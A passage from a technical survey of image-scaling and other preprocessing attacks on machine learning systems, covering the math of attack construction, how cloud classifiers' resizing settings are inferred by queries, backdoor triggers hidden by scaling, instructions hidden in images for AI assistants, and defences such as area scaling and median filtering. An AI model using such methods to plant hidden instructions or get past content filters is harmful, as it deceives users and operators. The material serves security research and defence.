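# Attacks on machine learning systems that exploit preprocessing and other implementation details

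## What happens to an input before the model sees it

A machine learning model that classifies photographs receives a grid of numbers, which other software produces by opening the image file, converting its colours and shrinking the picture to a size the model accepts. Everything done to an input before it reaches the model is called preprocessing. For text, this can include splitting it into tokens, converting it to lower case and removing common words (Quiring, 2023, *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*).

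Most research on attacks against machine learning concerns the model, but a smaller body of work, going back to about 2016, covers attacks on the software around it. These attacks exploit implementation artefacts, meaning behaviour that comes from how a programmer coded or configured a step and that an attacker can use without relying on anything the model learned. The best-studied case is the image-scaling attack, in which someone alters a large picture so that it turns into a different picture when software shrinks it.

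### One photograph, from upload to answer

Suppose someone uploads a 4000×3000-pixel JPEG to a service that runs VGG19, an older image classifier that accepts only 224×224-pixel images.

The service must first decode the file. A JPEG stores the strengths of a set of wave patterns, and a decoder rebuilds the pixels from them by computing the inverse discrete cosine transform. This transform has an exact definition, but some libraries use a faster approximation. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark from SenseTime, Yale and Beihang University, found that the common libraries OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg produce different pixel values from the same file.

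Other file formats allow larger differences. Besides red, green and blue, a PNG can carry an alpha channel, which sets how transparent each pixel is. A viewer that shows a grey value c with opacity α on a background b displays αc + (1 − α)b. For a dark pixel with c = 40 and α = 0.5 on a white page (b = 255), a person sees a mid-grey of about 148, while software that discards the alpha channel passes 40 to the model. *Transparency Attacks* (2024) uses this difference to make image files that show a person one picture and give the model another. In *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024), the February 2024 version of GPT-4 Vision described a falling stock chart where a person looking at the same file saw a rising one. The two pictures must roughly match in light and dark for the attack to work.

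Colour conversion comes next and is mostly harmless. Many hardware decoders save memory by outputting a format that separates brightness from colour, and converting this back to red, green and blue does not quite restore the original values.

Then the software shrinks the picture. Bilinear interpolation, a common default, computes each output pixel as a weighted average of four input pixels. A 224×224 output has 50,176 pixels, so at most about 200,000 of the photograph's 12 million pixels, under 2%, can influence the model's answer. Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, made a single file that shows a sloth at full size, a shark at 299×299 (the input size of another classifier, Inception V3) and a boat at 224×224.

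Some vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, no longer fit every image to a fixed square. According to *Shape and Substance* (2026), LLaVA v1.5 resized or padded every image to a square such as 336×336, whereas LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL adapt to the image's shape, typically turning an upright phone picture into two crops plus one view of the whole. This keeps more detail but still involves resizing, because the overall view is a shrunken copy and the crops may be too.

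Finally, the software converts the pixel values from whole numbers between 0 and 255 into the number format the model uses. This is usually 32-bit floating point, though some hardware allows only 16-bit numbers or 8-bit integers. Every operation in the network then rounds its result. The rounding has little effect in ordinary use, but it can invalidate a mathematical proof that a network's answer will not change.

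*SysNoise* also measured what these differences cost when nobody is attacking. It trained classifiers with one software setup, then changed one step at a time and recorded how many percentage points of accuracy they lost on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Two of its models give an idea of the spread:

| Change after training | ResNet-50 | Swin-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Different JPEG decoder (average) | 0.98 | 0.18 |
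| Different resizing method (average) | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Different resizing method (worst) | 1.69 | 1.76 |
| Colour converted back and forth | 0.09 | 1.21 |
| 8-bit integer arithmetic | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| All mismatches combined | 3.95 | 4.93 |

The combined figure for ResNet-50 includes one further mismatch, in how the network treats the edges of its internal grids, which does not apply to Swin-Tiny. A loss of four points is enough to put ResNet-50 below the smaller ResNet-34. Adversarial training, the standard way to harden a model against manipulated inputs, made the losses larger for 80% of the kinds of mismatch. Randomly varying the decoder or the resizing method during training helped.

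### Would the attack work against a perfect model?

An adversarial example is an input with small changes computed to make the model itself err. For example, such changes to the pixels of a panda picture can make a classifier label it "gibbon", even though it still shows a panda. A scaling attack can look the same from outside, because a harmless-looking picture also gets the wrong label.

A scaling attack would succeed even against a perfect model, one that responds to any grid of numbers as a careful person looking at exactly that grid would, because the scaled-down grid really does show something else. An adversarial example would fail against this model, since a careful person looking at a slightly altered panda still sees a panda. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, noting that scaling attacks would work even on networks that resist adversarial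 examples.

Lohn paired 1,000 ImageNet pictures at random, hid one of each pair inside a 2000×2000 version of the other, and gave the results to Inception V3. The model classified the hidden pictures correctly 86.6% of the time, compared with 86.9% for untampered pictures, so a more accurate classifier would have made the attack more reliable. VGG16, which takes 224×224 inputs, never identified the hidden picture, but artifacts in the shrunken image cut its accuracy on the visible one from 71.3% to 34.3%.

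*Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) reverses the scaling attack by changing the large picture while keeping the shrunken one exactly the same. Resizing code commonly uses whole-number weights, so some patterns of whole-number changes cancel out exactly. For bicubic resizing (a smoother relative of bilinear) at half size, adding 1, −3, 3 and −1 to four neighbouring columns of pixels, or any multiple of these, leaves the output unchanged. The researchers used such patterns to draw marks that a person can count. One image might show three marks and its twin two, but the model receives identical numbers for both. No model can then average more than 50% across the pair when asked how many marks there are, however long it reasons. All 45 pairs they built for three models passed the check for identity, and the model's output scores were exactly the same within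 each of the 18 pairs where they could be compared.

This construction is more useful for measurement than as a practical attack. It worked for 17 of the 20 resizing configurations the researchers examined. All 17 shrink the image by a whole-number ratio, and natural images rarely have dimensions that allow this. When the researchers resized 200 benchmark images to fit, only 8 ended up with clearly legible marks. Still, the construction rules out, in principle, the objection that a sufficiently good model would have noticed the marks.

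Some cases do not fit the test cleanly. The decoder differences in *SysNoise* come from software, but they change the image too slightly for a person to see, and a perfect model would not be affected by them. By the test, they are therefore a model weakness exposed by an implementation detail. An attacker can also combine the two kinds of weakness, using the pixels that the resizer ignores to make an ordinary adversarial example easier to find.

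The test is harder to apply to AI assistants because of prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content that an AI system reads and then follows as if its user had given them. If someone hides a sentence in an image so that it becomes readable only after shrinking, the resizer is to blame for the user not seeing it, and even a perfect reader would read it in the shrunken image. But an assistant that never obeyed instructions in images would be safe even with the same faulty resizer. It probably makes more sense to apply the test to each step of such an attack than to the attack as a whole.

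### What attackers want and what they know

An attacker's simplest goal is to make the model give a wrong label. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, sent Baidu's image service a picture that looks like a sheep to a person, and the service labeled it "Grey Wolf" with a confidence of 0.94. Someone could use the same method to get past a censor or a content filter.

Other attackers tamper with training data to give a model a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it give the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a certain trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. Anyone who inspects the training images might spot the pattern, but Quiring and colleagues point out that a scaling attack can hide it, because the pattern then appears only in the shrunken copies the model learns from. Attackers who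 target AI assistants often try to plant an instruction, as described above, and the damage depends on what the assistant has permission to do.

To mount a scaling attack, an attacker needs to know only which resizing method the system uses and what size it shrinks images to. The attack does not depend on the model, its training data or its internal features. An attacker with full access can read both settings from the code. One who can only send queries and see the answers can find them by trial and error, because the popular libraries offer only a handful of methods and models use a few standard input sizes. In a 2019 study, Xiao and colleagues inferred the settings this way and fooled services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent.

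Guessing the preprocessing is more complicated in newer pipelines, but still possible. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) probes vision-language models through queries alone and must determine whether the hidden software crops the image. It does this by placing bold markers or short text strings within a few pixels of each border and asking the model which ones it can see.

### Ordinary bugs in machine learning libraries

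Before anyone published a scaling attack, two groups looked for conventional bugs in machine learning software and the libraries it depends on. In *Summoning Demons* (2017), Stevens, Hong and colleagues worked mainly on OpenCV and on Malheur, a program that groups malicious software by its behaviour. They used a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on many mutated inputs and records which ones crash it. Because they were more interested in wrong answers than in crashes, they made OpenCV's face detector crash whenever it found no face, then started the fuzzer from a portrait. After 10.1 million mutations, the fuzzer had produced a valid JPEG that Google Photos displays as a face but OpenCV renders only in part, so the detector misses it. The researchers stress that this attack does not depend on the learned model. They found seven bugs in total: three in OpenCV, two in Malheur, one in the machine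 learning library Scikit-Learn and one in libarchive, which unpacks compressed files.

Three bugs that allowed an attacker to crash the program or run code on the machine received CVE numbers, which identify entries in the public catalogue of security flaws. Bugs that only corrupted the program's output received none, and maintainers marked many of them WONTFIX. Stevens and colleagues could not say who was responsible for some of the repairs, such as whether Malheur's maintainers should answer for a flaw in libarchive.

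In *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) examined the frameworks Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. The amount of code involved helps explain the flaws they found. TensorFlow had more than 887,000 lines, and Caffe drew on 137 other packages. The researchers reported 15 flaws with CVE numbers, all in supporting packages, including 11 in OpenCV. One flaw sent a sound classifier into an endless loop. Another let a malformed BMP image write past the end of a block of memory, which the researchers used to open a remote shell on a machine running a Caffe sample program. They also mentioned briefly that frameworks and desktop image viewers sometimes parse the same file differently, which could let someone pollute training data unnoticed.

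That remark describes the later attacks better than it describes the 15 bugs. Memory errors are undisputed bugs, whereas a resizer that reads 2% of the pixels works as documented. The 2019 scaling study explicitly distinguished its target from coding flaws such as memory errors.

### Three ways to respond

A component fix changes the faulty step to remove the behaviour the attack needs. An input filter leaves the step unchanged and tries to detect or destroy attack inputs before they reach it. Containment limits what the system can do when an attack gets through, for example by having it ask the user before it sends an email.

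*Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) describes an attack on object detectors that discard a video's alpha channel, which stores transparency, and suggests both a fix and a filter. The fix is for the detector's software to lay each frame over a black background, as standard video players do, so that the model and the viewer get the same picture. This removes the mismatch, at least as long as the viewer's player also shows black. The filter examines the transparency values of each frame and flags unnatural patterns, such as uneven transparency in the middle of the scene. It depends on a guess about what attacks look like, which leaves it open to adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defence.

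Stevens and colleagues had already proposed a filter that opens every image in a second library, Pillow's predecessor PIL, and rejects any that fail to load. Only 7 of the 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV got through, about 0.2%. But the filter also let through the JPEG with the vanishing face, because nothing was wrong with the file.

Fixes can have drawbacks. *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (2024) describes a compatibility flaw between OpenCV and an Intel plugin. The first patch slowed the program down and could produce incorrect results, so developers had to patch it again. Quiring argues that detection is useful even where a robust resizer exists, because the robust resizer is slower than the vulnerable kind, the operator of a proprietary system may be unable to change the resizer, and a fix does not reveal who is attacking or which images in an existing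 collection have been tampered with.

Containment does not prevent the model from receiving the wrong picture or a hidden sentence. It helps most when a system acts on what it reads, as an assistant with access to someone's calendar does, and least when the system only outputs a label.

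## The image that changes when it is shrunk

An image-scaling attack involves four pictures. The source image is the harmless picture that a person should see, and the target image is the small picture that the model should receive. The attacker uses both to make an attack image, which is the same size as the source and should look like it. Shrinking the attack image produces the output image, which should look like the target.

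Nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest way to shrink an image, makes this easy because it copies one pixel from each region of the large image and discards the rest. Suppose software shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height, so that each 4×4 block becomes one pixel, and every pixel in one block has the value 40, a dark grey. The attacker raises only the pixel that the software will copy, from 40 to 240. The software then returns 240, which is nearly white. But the block's average has risen only from 40 to 52.5, and a person still sees dark grey because the eye blends neighbouring pixels at a normal viewing distance. The attacker can write a whole small picture into the large one by setting the copied pixel in every block.

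Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) first described the attack in *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, using a similar example in which a 4×4 image shrinks to 2×2 and three quarters of the pixels have no effect on the result. They did not yet have software to make attack images automatically. They suggested bicubic interpolation as a more robust alternative, but their own automated attack weakened the case for it two years later.

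Plain copying still works with bilinear interpolation. Lohn made his picture of a sloth, a shark and a boat by writing each target pixel into all four positions that the software averages. The weighted average of four equal values is that same value, whatever the weights.

### Computing the smallest change

Copying pixels takes no account of how conspicuous the result is. In their 2019 study, Xiao and colleagues instead posed the attack as an optimisation problem. Call the source image S, the target T and the change to the source Δ, so that the attack image is A = S + Δ. The attacker has two objectives: the shrunken A should look like T, and A itself should look like S. In the notation of Quiring and colleagues, the problem is to

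minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε,

with every pixel of A between 0 and 255. The first expression is the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. The second is the largest difference at any single pixel between the output and the target, and ε is the attacker's tolerance for it. Xiao and colleagues set ε to 1% of the maximum pixel value, or about 2.5 brightness levels.

The output has to stay within a fixed distance of the target, but the attack image only has to be as close to the source as that requirement allows. So a solution can satisfy every constraint and still look wrong to a person.

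(There is also a weak form of the attack, in which the attacker specifies only the target and makes the large image as different from it as possible. Quiring and colleagues set this form aside because the large image comes out meaningless and easy to spot.)

To solve the problem, the attacker needs a formula for the scaling step. Common libraries shrink an image in one direction and then in the other, and each pass takes weighted sums of pixels. The whole operation is therefore two matrix multiplications:

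D = L · S · R

If S has m rows and n columns and the output D has m′ rows and n′ columns, then L is an m′ × m matrix that shrinks the height and R is an n × n′ matrix that shrinks the width. Each row of L holds the weights for one row of the output. For example, when the Pillow library shrinks four pixels to two with its bilinear method, the weights are 3/7, 3/7, 1/7 and 0 for the first output pixel and 0, 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7 for the second, so a column with values a, b, c and d becomes (3a + 3b + c)/7 and (b + 3c + 3d)/7.

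The weights depend only on the scaling method and the input and output sizes, so the attacker can compute them once and reuse them for any picture. The attacker can also find them without reading the library's code. Xiao and colleagues ran the scaling function on a square image that is black except for a white diagonal. Each column has a single white pixel, so shrinking only the height shows how much that pixel contributes to each row of the output. Dividing the output by 255 gives an approximation of L, and adjusting each row to sum to one corrects most of the rounding error. Shrinking only the width gives R in the same way.

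What remains is a very large problem. An 800×600 source has 480,000 unknowns in each colour channel, so the researchers split it up and worked backwards through the scaling. With a 224×224 target, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Shrink only the width of the source, which gives an intermediate picture of 600 rows and 224 columns.
2. For each of the 224 columns, find the smallest change that makes L turn it into the matching column of the target. The altered columns form a new intermediate picture, A′.
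3. Go back to the full-size source. For each of its 600 rows, find the smallest change that makes R turn it into the matching row of A′.

Each piece is a quadratic program (it minimises a sum of squares under linear constraints) with at most 800 unknowns, which standard solvers handle easily. Solving the two directions separately can miss the best overall answer, but the researchers reported only a slight loss of precision.

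The shrunken image can be practically identical to the target. In a test on a sample program included with the Caffe framework, a 672×224 picture of a sheep became a wolf when shrunk, and the classifier's five highest scores matched its scores for the original wolf picture to four decimal places. The scores for a hidden cat matched just as closely, although the classifier mistook both the hidden cat and the original for a lynx. The target can also resemble the source picture. Other examples removed a car from a street scene and changed a no-left-turn sign into one that orders a left turn.

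### Finding the settings of a commercial service

To infer the settings of a cloud service, Xiao and colleagues made attack images for many combinations of scaling method and input size and checked which ones worked. Most common classifiers at the time took square inputs between 201 and 300 pixels wide, so the researchers considered the 100 sizes in that range, with two libraries (OpenCV and Pillow) and three methods (nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic), for a total of 600 combinations.

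To save queries, they tested four combinations at a time. Each probe was a large white image with four regions, in which they hid a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat. Each animal would appear only under its own combination of settings, so an answer of "zebra" suggested that the zebra's settings were the right ones. The full search took 150 probes and at most several minutes. The researchers then hid a wolf in a picture of a sheep for each service:

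| Service | Inferred input size | Inferred method | Answer for the sheep picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 227×227 | OpenCV bilinear | "wolf", 0.98 |
| Baidu | 256×256 | OpenCV bicubic | "Grey Wolf", 0.94 |
| Aliyun | 224×224 | OpenCV bilinear | "Grey Wolf", 0.49 |
| Tencent | 224×224 | OpenCV bilinear | "Grey Wolf", 0.88 |

For a larger test, the researchers collected 935 pictures in 17 categories, none showing sheep or similar animals. They cropped the pictures to 800×600 and hid the same sheep in each. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the top answer every time. Azure returns several kinds of description, which makes its results harder to summarise, but it tagged more than 60% of the pictures "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. After the researchers reported the problem, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed it and began working on fixes. Microsoft acknowledged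 it and discussed possible solutions with the researchers.

These results are strong evidence for the first objective but little evidence for or against the second, because the researchers did not report asking anyone to look at the 935 attack images. Shrinking an 800×600 picture to these input sizes reduces each side by a factor of about 2.3 to 3.6. A later user study suggests that people may well have noticed the sheep in many of the attack images.

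In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) later used the attack against the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, adjusting their images step by step based on its answers.

### Why a few pixels decide the result

Xiao and colleagues showed that the attack worked on several scaling methods but did not explain what those methods had in common. Quiring and colleagues used signal processing to explain it.

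All the usual methods slide a small window of weights, known as a kernel, along the image. The window stops at regular intervals, and at each stop the software computes a weighted sum of the pixels underneath. For a single row of pixels s(u) and a kernel w, output pixel p is

d(p) = Σ w(pβ − u) · s(u), summed over all positions u.

The scaling ratio β is the side length of the original image divided by that of the shrunken one, and it sets the distance between the window's stops. The kernel width σ is the number of neighbouring pixels the window combines along one direction. If β is larger than σ, the window skips some pixels.

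This gives an upper limit on r, the share of the image's pixels that can affect the output:

r ≤ (σₕ · σᵥ) / (βₕ · βᵥ)

The subscripts stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. With β = 4 in both directions, nearest-neighbour scaling (σ = 1) uses 1/16 of the pixels. Bilinear scaling with a fixed width of σ = 2, as in OpenCV and TensorFlow, uses at most 4/16, or 1/4. The share falls with the square of the ratio:

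| Scaling ratio β | Nearest-neighbour (σ = 1) | Bilinear, fixed width (σ = 2) | Bicubic, fixed width (σ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 11% | 44% | 100% |
| 4 | 6% | 25% | 100% |
| 5 | 4% | 16% | 64% |
| 10 | 1% | 4% | 16% |

The formula can give values above 100% when neighbouring windows overlap, and the table caps these.

In the 4×4 block from the beginning of this section, OpenCV's bilinear method averages the four central pixels. Changing just one of them from 40 to 240 raises the output only to 90, so the attacker has to change all four to get 240. To shift one output pixel by d, the squares of the attacker's pixel changes must add up to at least d²/Σwᵢ², where the wᵢ are the weights of the pixels under the window. (This ignores overlapping windows and the limits of 0 and 255.) For a shift of 200, the minimum is 40,000 if one pixel has all the weight and 160,000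 if four pixels share it equally. If all sixteen pixels counted equally, the minimum would be 640,000 and every pixel would have to become 240, so the block would no longer resemble the source.

The weights therefore matter as well as the number of pixels. A kernel can use every pixel and still give most of the weight to the few near its centre, in which case the limit on r makes the method look safer than it is.

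An attacker usually cannot change the kernel width but can often choose the scaling ratio by starting from a larger source image. One drawback, noted in the 2017 preprint, is that an image of unusual size may arouse suspicion. Large images are less suspicious where 12-megapixel phone photographs are normal.

Some ratios help the attacker further. Quiring and colleagues noticed that when β is an odd whole number, the centre of OpenCV's window lands exactly on a pixel. The bilinear, bicubic and still wider Lanczos kernels all give zero weight to pixels a whole number of steps from the centre, so only one pixel counts and the software in effect does nearest-neighbour scaling. Every whole-number ratio had this effect in the TensorFlow version they examined. For a model with 224×224 inputs, an attacker could resize the source to 1120×1120, which gives a ratio of 5. The sheep image that became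 a wolf in Caffe shrank from 672 pixels wide to 224, a ratio of 3. By this rule, OpenCV's bilinear method would have used one column of pixels in three.

### Aliasing and the Nyquist condition

Shrinking an image means sampling it, or keeping values only at certain intervals. According to the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, samples determine a signal unambiguously only if the sampling rate is at least twice the highest frequency in the signal:

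f_T ≥ 2 · f_max

In an image, frequency means how often a pattern repeats over a given distance. Software that keeps every fourth pixel can correctly capture only patterns that take eight pixels or more to repeat.

After the attacker has altered several identical blocks in a row, one line of pixels might read 40, 240, 40, 40, 40, 240, 40, 40. This pattern repeats every four pixels, so capturing even its slowest component would take a sample at every second pixel. If the software keeps every fourth pixel and starts on a bright one, it gets 240, 240, 240. If it starts one pixel later, it gets 40, 40, 40. Either way, the samples look like an even surface, with no sign of the original pattern.

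Sampling an image too sparsely can produce false patterns, known as aliasing. This can happen by accident, as when stripes appear on finely woven cloth in a shrunken photograph, and software can prevent it by smoothing the image before sampling. Quiring and colleagues describe the scaling attack as targeted aliasing, because the attacker adds fine detail at exactly the interval at which the software samples.

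This also explains why a simple attack image works at only one size. Lohn hid his shark so that it would appear when the picture was shrunk to 299×299 pixels. When he shrank the picture to a size one pixel larger or smaller, traces of the shark remained only in the corners. The sampling positions for 299 and 300 pixels almost coincide near the edges, but towards the middle they differ by up to half a sampling step, so the software samples pixels from the sloth instead.

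### When people notice the hidden picture

Quiring and colleagues tested the two objectives separately. They took 600 source images from ImageNet, 120 in each of five bands of scaling ratio (2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, 5 to 7.5 and 7.5 to 10), and paired each with a random target image of a different class. If an image's horizontal and vertical ratios differed, they used the smaller one to choose its band. They attacked the nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic methods of OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow. When the solver found no solution, they gradually raised the tolerance ε from 1 to as much as 50 brightness levels, because a single difficult row or column could otherwise make an attack fail.

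For the first objective, they counted an attack as successful if the classifier VGG19's five most likely labels for the output included at least one of its five for the target. Nearly all attacks succeeded, except those on Pillow's bilinear method, where the success rate was 87% because the solver found no solution for some pairs. This standard is lenient, but Lohn's results with only the top label suggest that the leniency made little difference.

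For the second objective, 36 people looked at attack images, three from each band. They were asked which of three classes they could see, the source's, the hidden target's or an unrelated one. An attack succeeded only if the participant chose the source class alone. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the hidden pictures once the scaling ratio exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they noticed the hidden picture every time, whatever the ratio. The source and attack images were also compared using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of similarity, and the results showed the same trend. The researchers regarded values above 25 decibels as a strong match and values below 15 as a failed attack. For OpenCV and TensorFlow, the similarity rose with the scaling ratio and passed 25 decibels.

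The difference comes from the kernel width. Pillow widens its window in proportion to the ratio, to 2β for bilinear scaling and 4β for bicubic. Putting 2β into the formula for r gives 4 at every ratio, so every pixel affects the output, most of them through several windows, and a larger source image no longer helps the attacker. Two programs can therefore both use "bilinear" scaling while only one is open to a hidden attack. Pillow's nearest-neighbour method has no such protection, and in the version tested it was the default for programmers who used Pillow directly.

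In 2019, Xiao and colleagues listed Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods among those they attacked successfully. This is compatible with the 2020 finding because the 2019 study counted an attack as successful if it met the constraints of the optimisation problem and fooled the application. Neither condition limits how visible the change can be. By this measure, the attacks on Pillow in the 2020 experiment also succeed.

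The ratio of 5 is probably higher than an attacker needs. The participants saw the hidden picture's class listed as a possible answer, a hint that someone scrolling past an image would not have. A real attacker could also choose a source and target that go well together, or use one of the whole-number ratios, which the researchers deliberately did not exploit. Brightness is especially important when choosing the pair, because a black target in a white source leaves visible dark dots even when the solver finds a solution, according to Xiao and colleagues.

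Whether a system reaches such ratios depends on its input size. A 4000×3000 photograph shrunk to 224×224 has a ratio of more than 13 along its shorter side. For current AI image editors, *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026) gives ratios between 1.7 and 7.1 for a 12-megapixel photograph, so some are above the threshold and others below it. The paper also assumes that the editors smooth the image before sampling, which would make the ratio matter much less.

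### Starting from raw camera data

Other processing before the scaling can disrupt the attack. Xiao and colleagues noted that cropping changes which pixels the software samples, blurring or sharpening changes their values, and rotating by an arbitrary angle usually breaks the attack's calculation. They argued that an attacker who knows exactly what a step does can often apply the reverse operation in advance.

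Li and Chen (2022), in *Adversarial RAW*, tested the attack on a long chain of such steps, the processing inside a digital camera. A camera sensor produces raw data with a single value at each position. The camera's image signal processor then fills in the missing colours (demosaicing), removes noise and corrects the colours. Li and Chen altered the raw data so that the finished photograph would be an attack image.

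These steps do not reduce to two matrices, so instead of the row-and-column method, the researchers minimised a single quantity, the average squared difference between the source and attack images plus c times the average squared difference between the target and the output. A larger c brings the output closer to the target but makes the manipulation more visible. They used gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting the raw values to reduce this quantity, which requires knowing how each raw value affects the finished picture.

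For two simple processing chains, they could calculate this response directly. They used 86 raw files from a Canon EOS 6D and five target images, and every attack produced the intended label when c was 2.5 or above. OpenISP is a more complex pipeline that does not allow the direct calculation, so they ran raw image patches through it and trained a neural network on the results to imitate it. The attacks they computed on the imitation had a 100% success rate on OpenISP itself, for both nearest-neighbour and bicubic scaling. In further tests that assumed a camera using OpenISP, the rate was the same against Baidu's animal classifier and three standard image classifiers. The object detector YOLOv5 also labelled the attack images as the target.

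The evidence that these attacks stay hidden is weaker. Li and Chen accepted an attack if their measure of the change was below 0.025, and they reported no test with human viewers. All five targets met this limit with nearest-neighbour scaling, but with bicubic scaling one clearly exceeded it and another exceeded it very slightly. If the measure is the average squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1, as their formula suggests, 0.025 corresponds to about 16 decibels, barely above the level at which Quiring and colleagues considered an attack to have failed. Average and median filters on the raw data reduced the attacks' success rate to zero, though the classifier did not always recognise the original picture afterwards.

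To use this method, an attacker must be able to change the data between the sensor and the processor, and someone with that much access could probably substitute a different photograph. The 2017 preprint had already considered a compromised sensor and gave a reason to prefer the scaling attack anyway: a person who checks the full-size photograph sees nothing unusual.

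## Repairing the scaling step

A scaling attack works because the software computes the small picture from a few pixels of the large one, so the direct repair is to make every pixel affect the result. Quiring and colleagues set two conditions for a safe scaler. It must use every pixel at least once, which requires a window of weights at least as wide as the distance between its successive positions (σ ≥ β), and it must weight all the pixels in the window equally.

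Area scaling meets both conditions by replacing each block of pixels with its average. For the earlier 4×4 block, in which the attacker raised one dark grey pixel from 40 to 240, it returns 52.5 instead of 240. To get 240 from area scaling, the attacker needs the block's 16 values to add up to 3,840. No pixel can go above 255, so the attacker has to change 15 of the 16, for example by setting 14 to 255 and one to 230 and leaving the last at 40.

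This extends to whole images. To shift a block's average by d with the smallest sum of squared changes, the attacker must shift every pixel in the block by d. The average squared difference between the attack image and the source therefore must be at least as large as that between the target and the normally shrunken source, apart from the small tolerance ε. Starting from a larger source image does not change this.

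### Kernel widths in three libraries

Quiring and colleagues read the source code of OpenCV 4.1, Pillow 6.0 and TensorFlow 1.14 and found these kernel widths:

| Method | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not offered | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

So all three libraries already contained a safe method, but none of the frameworks built on them used it by default. Pillow's bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos methods meet the first condition but not the second. Their windows overlap so much that a change made for one output pixel also affects neighbouring output pixels, which the attacker must compensate for.

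Participants in the user study had noticed every ordinary attack on Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, so the researchers designed an attack for Pillow. They imitated the sparse attacks that work on OpenCV by letting the solver change two pixels freely and the rest by at most 10 brightness levels. In tests on 120 image pairs with scaling ratios between 4 and 5, the attack never produced the target's label with bilinear scaling. It did so only once with bicubic scaling, in an image where the target was plainly visible.

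### Attacks designed for area scaling

The original attack handles rows and columns separately, which does not work for area scaling because that method averages rectangular blocks. Quiring and colleagues therefore designed two new attacks. One spreads the change over all the pixels of a block. The other sets one pixel after another to 255 (or to 0, if the block has to become darker) until the block has the required average.

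Both attacks produced the target's label every time, but they largely overwrote the source image. The researchers measured the damage with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is defined for 8-bit images as

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the average squared difference between the source and the attack image. At 25 decibels, the mark for a strong match, pixels differ by about 14 brightness levels (taking the square root of the MSE). The attack that spread the change averaged 8.6 decibels, or about 95 levels, and the one that concentrated it averaged 6.7, or about 118. The concentrated attack changed around half of all pixels in most images and 28% in the most favourable ones.

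The researchers then made the task easier by pairing each target with the source image that most resembled it after shrinking. For the 100 best pairs, the averages rose to 16 and 12 decibels. The first is slightly above the 15-decibel failure mark, but the researchers still judged all these attacks to have failed, because they could see the target in every image. They relied on their own inspection, because the user study did not cover attacks on area scaling. The algebra above still supports their verdict, since the similarity rose only because the sources and targets were already more alike.

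### Rebuilding the pixels that the scaler reads

Area scaling weakens the manipulated pixels but does not remove them. The block in the example comes out at 52.5 instead of 40. Such traces were too faint to make the classifier recognise the target, but they sometimes kept it from recognising the source.

The second defence therefore keeps the vulnerable scaler and cleans the image first. It works as follows:

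1. From the scaling method and the image sizes, work out which pixels the scaler will read.
2. Around each of these pixels, take a window that is 2β pixels wide and 2β high, and leave out every pixel that the scaler will read.
3. Replace the pixel in the middle with the median of the remaining ones.
4. Shrink the image as before.

With nearest-neighbour scaling and a ratio of 4, the window measures 8×8 pixels, and the scaler ignores about 60 of them. If the surroundings are an even dark grey, these ignored pixels all have the value 40, so the filter changes the attacker's pixel from 240 back to 40.

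This is an input filter, but it needs only the scaler's settings and no assumptions about what attacks look like. It is better suited to large scaling ratios than to small ones because it needs enough pixels that the scaler ignores.

A faster version replaces each pixel with a random one from the window instead of the median. The result is noisier, and the same image can come out differently each time. The researchers calculate that at a ratio of 5 and a target size of 200×200, an attacker would have to guess among 4 million combinations. They multiply 40,000 pixels by 100 choices each, but the choices are independent, so the number of possible images is about 100 to the power of 40,000. Neither number is a good measure of security, because an attacker can improve the odds for every pixel at once by changing more of the surrounding image.

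To test the filters, the researchers used the attack images that had met both objectives against a vulnerable scaler. None of them produced the target's label after either filter. The classifier's original prediction also mostly returned (the ranges cover seven combinations of library and scaling method):

| Filter | Original prediction recovered from attack images | Prediction correct on unmodified images |
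|---|---|---|
| Median | 99.6–100% | 98.9–99.6% |
| Random | 88.1–97.7% | 89.1–98.0% |

An attacker who knows about the median filter can try to make it return the manipulated value. If a window's median is 40 and the attacker needs 240, the smallest change is to raise the pixels closest to 240 until more than half of the window has reached it. The filter withstood this attack until the researchers allowed changes to about 40% of the pixels in each window, and the random filter withstood larger changes. But changing even 20% left clear traces. In a second user study on the median filter, participants recognised the hidden target in the vast majority of cases. In a few, they named only the target because the source was too distorted to identify.

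### What "all possible attack variants" covers

Quiring and colleagues write that their defence "prevents all possible attack variants". They consider a strong attacker who knows the scaling method, the target size and every detail of the defence, and who can choose the source and target freely. The attacker must still meet both objectives of the attack.

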